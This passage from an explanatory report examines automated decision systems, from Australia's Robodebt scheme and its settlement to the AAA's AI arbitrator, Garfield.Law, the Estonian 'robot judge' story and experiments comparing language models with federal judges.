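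Failure to detect the problem was not the main reason for the delay. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government set up in August 2022 under the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes describes a rushed program and little interest in whether it was legal. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of a legal basis. Better statistics would not have helped much if officials were hiding what they already knew.

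*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Federal Court refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the latest settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

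### Repayments and the 2025 settlement

The government first agreed to settle in 2020 by refunding or cancelling the unlawful debts, and in 2022 it distributed about A$112 million more to members of the class action. SBS reports that the law firm Gordon Legal later appealed because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence of misfeasance (the deliberate misuse of public office) that the original claimants did not have when they settled.

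In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. A company that funded the lawsuit will receive A$35 million of the compensation.

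About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). They will receive an average of roughly A$3,500 each after the funder's share, although individual amounts will vary. People who accept a fixed sum should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who ask for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, which is 13 years after the program began.

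The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds all the unlawful debts it had claimed.

### Automated cancellations for jobseekers

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, enforces the conditions of unemployment payments, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. When the system records a missed requirement, it can suspend the jobseeker's payment, and repeated failures can lead to cancellation. The jobseeker then has to show they met the requirement or had a reasonable excuse.

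In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully canceled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. A 2022 change in the law had given officials discretion over whether to cancel, so they needed to consider each person's circumstances. The automated process kept canceling payments without that step.

The government paused these cancellations in July 2024, about 27 months after the law changed, and the agencies accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations. They affected far fewer people than Robodebt, but losing an entire payment can leave someone unable to pay for rent or food while they contest the decision.

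A medical screening system can become less accurate when its patients or cameras change, but this software became unlawful because it wasn't updated when the law changed. Monitoring that checked only whether the program followed its original rules would not have detected the problem.

### Do these cases apply to learned systems?

One objection is that these programs failed because of bad law and policy, and that their simple rules are weak evidence about modern AI. Officials chose to average income, to treat a failure to reply as fraud and to ignore legal advice. A clerk could have calculated every false debt in Robodebt by hand, and in Michigan many accusations failed even when an investigator was involved.

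The objection is right about accuracy. The 85% reversal rate for MiDAS can't be used to estimate how often a learned model would be wrong about unemployment fraud. A good language model might also have avoided some of these mistakes by reading a claimant's written explanation and noticing that it described an honest error, whereas MiDAS could process only the boxes the claimant had ticked.

Robodebt's central problem was missing information, which a better model could not have supplied. A yearly income of A$26,000 could come from steady work, six months of work or a single large contract. A model trained on millions of pay records could estimate which was most likely, probably more accurately than averaging did. But establishing what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight would still have required payslips, bank statements or an employer's records.

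A more accurate model would also leave the burden of proof on the people it accused. If it were right about 90% of them and the government billed 433,000 people, about 43,000 of the bills would be wrong. Anyone who had moved house, lost their payslips or been too ill to reply would owe the money by default, just as under the old rules. They might also find it harder to defend themselves, because a tribunal can see why averaging is unsound but can't easily examine how a learned model reached its result.

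Automation also let a bad policy reach more people. Michigan's staff had been reluctant to find fraud, and they would have needed far more time to accuse so many people. When employees carry out a policy, some may object, slow down or make exceptions. Replacing them with software removes this informal check, whether the software uses fixed rules or a learned model.

Fixed rules made some faulty decisions easier to reverse once the programs ended. Australia could identify debts based only on averaging and refund them as a group. Michigan's reversals depended more on the facts of each case, and its staff took about two years to work through them. An agency that withdrew a faulty learned model would probably face the slower process, because it would have no single rule to search for and would have to decide each case again.

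## Machine decisions in arbitration, courts and legal services

MiDAS and Robodebt made binding decisions about people's debts using only fixed rules. Arbitration bodies, courts and law firms can now use language models, which can read a contract and write a reasoned decision. But the best-known legal AI projects have delegated less than their names suggest. A person still signs every award by the American "AI arbitrator", Estonia's "robot judge" never existed, and England's first AI law firm prepares claims for a court to decide.

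### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which has run such cases since 1926, launched its AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025. At first it handled only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It was trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG.

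The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, set out the process:

1. The claimant files a short description of the claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
2. The other party has 10 business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and any case that a contract commits to AAA arbitration goes through the traditional process.
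3. The parties take turns submitting arguments and evidence, with 10 business days for each round.
4. The AI summarizes the claims, evidence and legal sources, and the parties check the summaries.
5. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, who must disclose any conflict of interest.
6. The AI analyzes the key issues, takes comments from the arbitrator and drafts an award.
7. The arbitrator can "approve, edit, or rewrite any part of the draft award", and then signs it.

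Without a counterclaim or an extension, this takes about nine weeks plus the time the parties get to check the summaries. The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

Under the rules, both parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which has no effect until the arbitrator signs the award, so this is prior review. The clearest delegated decision is in step 5, where the AI selects the person who will review its draft. If a party objects that this person may not be impartial, the AAA will remove the reviewer, but the AI also selects the replacement.

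The arbitrator's review is probably more than nominal. The award is due five business days after the parties' feedback stage ends, which should be enough for a small dispute. The fee also limits the arbitrator's time. At $400 an hour, the whole $2,500 would pay for about six hours. A bigger concern is that the arbitrator sees the AI's analysis before deciding the case. Reviewers in the medical experiments often accepted wrong answers under similar conditions.

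The parties can catch some mistakes, such as a misread invoice, when they check the AI's summaries. But they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't challenge a legal error before the award is final. Afterwards, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. US courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, so a legal mistake that the arbitrator misses will usually stand.

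It would also be hard to show that an arbitrator had relied too much on the AI. A Canadian decision set aside an award for this reason, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious sign like an invented citation. Parties in AAA cases have agreed to an AI draft, so they would have to show that the arbitrator didn't properly review it. But they can't see the draft, and the rules bar them from calling the arbitrator to testify. Experts quoted in Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) link the growing use of AI to a rise in challenges to awards.

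The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI arbitrator resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the AAA published three weeks before the launch, gave almost the same figures and attributed them to "early testing". The figures are therefore weak evidence about real cases, and they don't measure whether the awards were right.

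A more useful figure would be how often arbitrators change the outcome of a draft. A low rate could mean that the drafts were good or that arbitrators reviewed them carelessly. To tell these apart, the AAA could ask a second arbitrator to decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft.

By early December 2026, the AAA was also offering the system for commercial disputes and had announced a "Resolution Simulator" based on the same technology. The AAA plans to add higher-value claims and cases with more than two parties. Each extension needs its own tests, because a system that learned from construction awards may be less reliable on other kinds of contract.

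### Estonia's robot judge and its payment orders

In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge". Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* repeated the story, saying that officials had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to build an AI system to decide claims under €7,000. The parties would be able to appeal to a human judge.

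Wired's story that Estonia was developing an AI judge was wrong. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading and said there had never been such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps and reduce the courts' workload. Estonia still had no AI judges in January 2025, according to Ellex's *Robot judge*, a summary of an article on the constitutional principle that reserves judicial decisions for human judges.

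Estonia does have a fast procedure that can settle a debt without a judge weighing the evidence. A creditor applies for a payment order and can enforce the order if the debtor doesn't object in time. If the debtor objects, the dispute goes to court. NJORD Law Firm reports that creditors filed 45,566 applications in 2020, compared with 33,658 other civil cases, and that the county courts had 152 judges.

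Payment orders are much easier to automate than judgments. The main questions are whether the application is complete and whether the debtor has objected, and software can check both using fixed rules. Nobody has to decide who is right unless the debtor disputes the claim.

The automated payment order procedure shares a weakness with MiDAS, because silence counts against the person. Someone who never receives the notice can end up with an enforceable order for money they don't owe, even if every automated step works correctly. But a debtor who objects gets a court hearing in which the creditor has to prove the debt, whereas under Robodebt, benefit recipients had to disprove theirs. The safety of an automated payment order therefore depends mostly on whether the notice arrives and how easy it is to object.

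### Garfield.Law

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, its first law firm to provide services purely through AI. The firm guides businesses through the small claims process, up to trial, to recover unpaid debts, according to the SRA's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that it takes debts of up to £10,000 and may expand into small claims over housing in need of repair. A commercial litigator and a quantum physicist founded the firm, which had five employees when the Law Gazette profiled it.

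Garfield acts only for claimants. It charges £2 per letter and can draft claim forms, settlement letters and replies to the other side's documents, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025). Claimants who use it delegate a lawyer's work rather than a judge's, since a court decides any claim the debtor contests.

Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, but a solicitor can be accountable for a letter without having read it. If a solicitor's time costs £120 an hour, a £2 fee pays for one minute. The firm may earn more from other services, but prices this low give it a strong reason to move from checking every document to checking a sample as it gains clients. A faulty letter could then reach a debtor before any lawyer had seen it.

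The debtor, who isn't the firm's client, has the least protection. A letter from a law firm may frighten someone into paying a bill they have good reason to dispute. If they ignore a court claim, the creditor can usually win by default. But many small businesses can't afford a lawyer to chase an unpaid invoice, and a £2 letter may get them money they are owed. To judge whether the service is fair, a regulator would need to know how many debtors contested their claims and how many of those debtors won, as well as how much money the firm recovered.

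### Models and judges deciding the same cases

None of these projects shows how well a language model would judge a case alone. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students.

The case was an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The main legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the commander's support was "specifically directed" at those crimes. Half of the participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half received one that supported reversing it. The case materials also described either a remorseful commander who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. The experimenters considered this difference legally irrelevant.

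Posner and Saran ran the model 25 times on each version. Their results imply that these shares of each group upheld the conviction:

| Precedent supports | Commander | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

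When precedent supported the conviction, all the judges upheld it for the unsympathetic commander, but only 40% did for the sympathetic one. The commander's character made little difference to the students or the model. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a higher court reading them would not have noticed its influence.

The table supports a more modest conclusion than Posner and Saran's, which is that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. The model upheld about three-quarters of convictions even when precedent supported reversal, and the students responded to precedent more strongly. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased toward upholding decisions, perhaps because appeals courts usually uphold them. But the precedent was not binding, so these decisions weren't necessarily wrong.

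The judges' figures are also uncertain, because only about eight judges saw each version. The judges had an hour to decide, and three gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did. But GPT-4o could not take in the full court documents at once, so it worked from summaries it had written.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings, and in 12 of them the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exception was GPT-4.1, which tended to follow precedent at one randomness setting and go against it at another. A court that wanted to use a model would therefore need to test the exact version and settings it planned to adopt.

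### A car accident case with newer models

The follow-up used a more ordinary dispute, taken from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges considered a car accident that badly injured a passenger. A court had valued her pain, scarring and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

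In half of the versions, the case was in a Wyoming court, which must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, it was in a South Dakota court, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran GPT-5 on the same materials 200 times. It reached the result that the experimenters considered correct every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Results for other models varied widely:

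| Model | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, although its score alone might suggest that it was guessing. It apparently applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of the court's own rule. A judge with the same misunderstanding would affect only the cases in one courtroom, but if a whole court system used that model, everyone with a similar case would get the same wrong answer.

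This is also why 200 correct runs are weaker evidence than 200 judges agreeing. They show that GPT-5 is consistent on eight versions of one dispute, but it could perform much worse in another area of law. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models changed their answers to up to half of the legal questions when asked again.

Both experiments also gave the models a finished set of facts. In many trials, the hardest task is deciding which witness to believe.

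### Whether stricter rule-following is a merit

In the accident case, the judges' departures from the law tended to favor fuller compensation. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. If so, it isn't obvious that GPT-5 was the better judge.

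Legal scholars have long disagreed about how judges decide cases and how they should. Formalists think judges should apply the law as written, because this treats like cases alike and leaves policy to elected legislators. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to morality and practical consequences, and many consider this valuable because it prevents unjust results and helps the law develop.

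Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions, which Posner and Saran discuss, supports the formalists. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered other things. A machine-learning model that predicted this risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. But researchers could measure success because the law had a single goal. There is no similar way to measure whether an accident victim should receive $250,000 or $750,000.

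A trial judge who avoids Kansas's damages cap by choosing Nebraska law, without mentioning the cap, helps one plaintiff and makes the decision harder for the defendant to challenge. Realists can point out that the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, but that court acted openly, gave its reasons and changed the law for everyone.

Posner and Saran also question whether all the judges' departures were errors. South Dakota's standard lets a court weigh several factors, including where the injury happened, so a judge could reasonably choose the law of the accident state. The gap between GPT-5 and the judges may therefore be smaller than it looks. This explanation doesn't apply to Wyoming, where the rule is clear. Only about a third of the judges there applied the cap when the accident was in Kansas and the plaintiff was the more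 sympathetic party, although very few judges saw that version.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o decided cases like a student, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than they are. This argument is weak because the experiment tested only the ability to ignore a defendant's personality. Students could be better than judges at that and still be worse at assessing witnesses or running a trial.

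Posner and Saran's practical suggestion is more convincing. They can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes where the rules are mechanical and widely accepted, with human judges reviewing the results. A judge could then openly depart from a rule that produced an unjust outcome. But reviews might be rare if the losing party had to request them. Most people whom Michigan's system accused of fraud never appealed, and neither did most patients whose insurers refused them nursing care.
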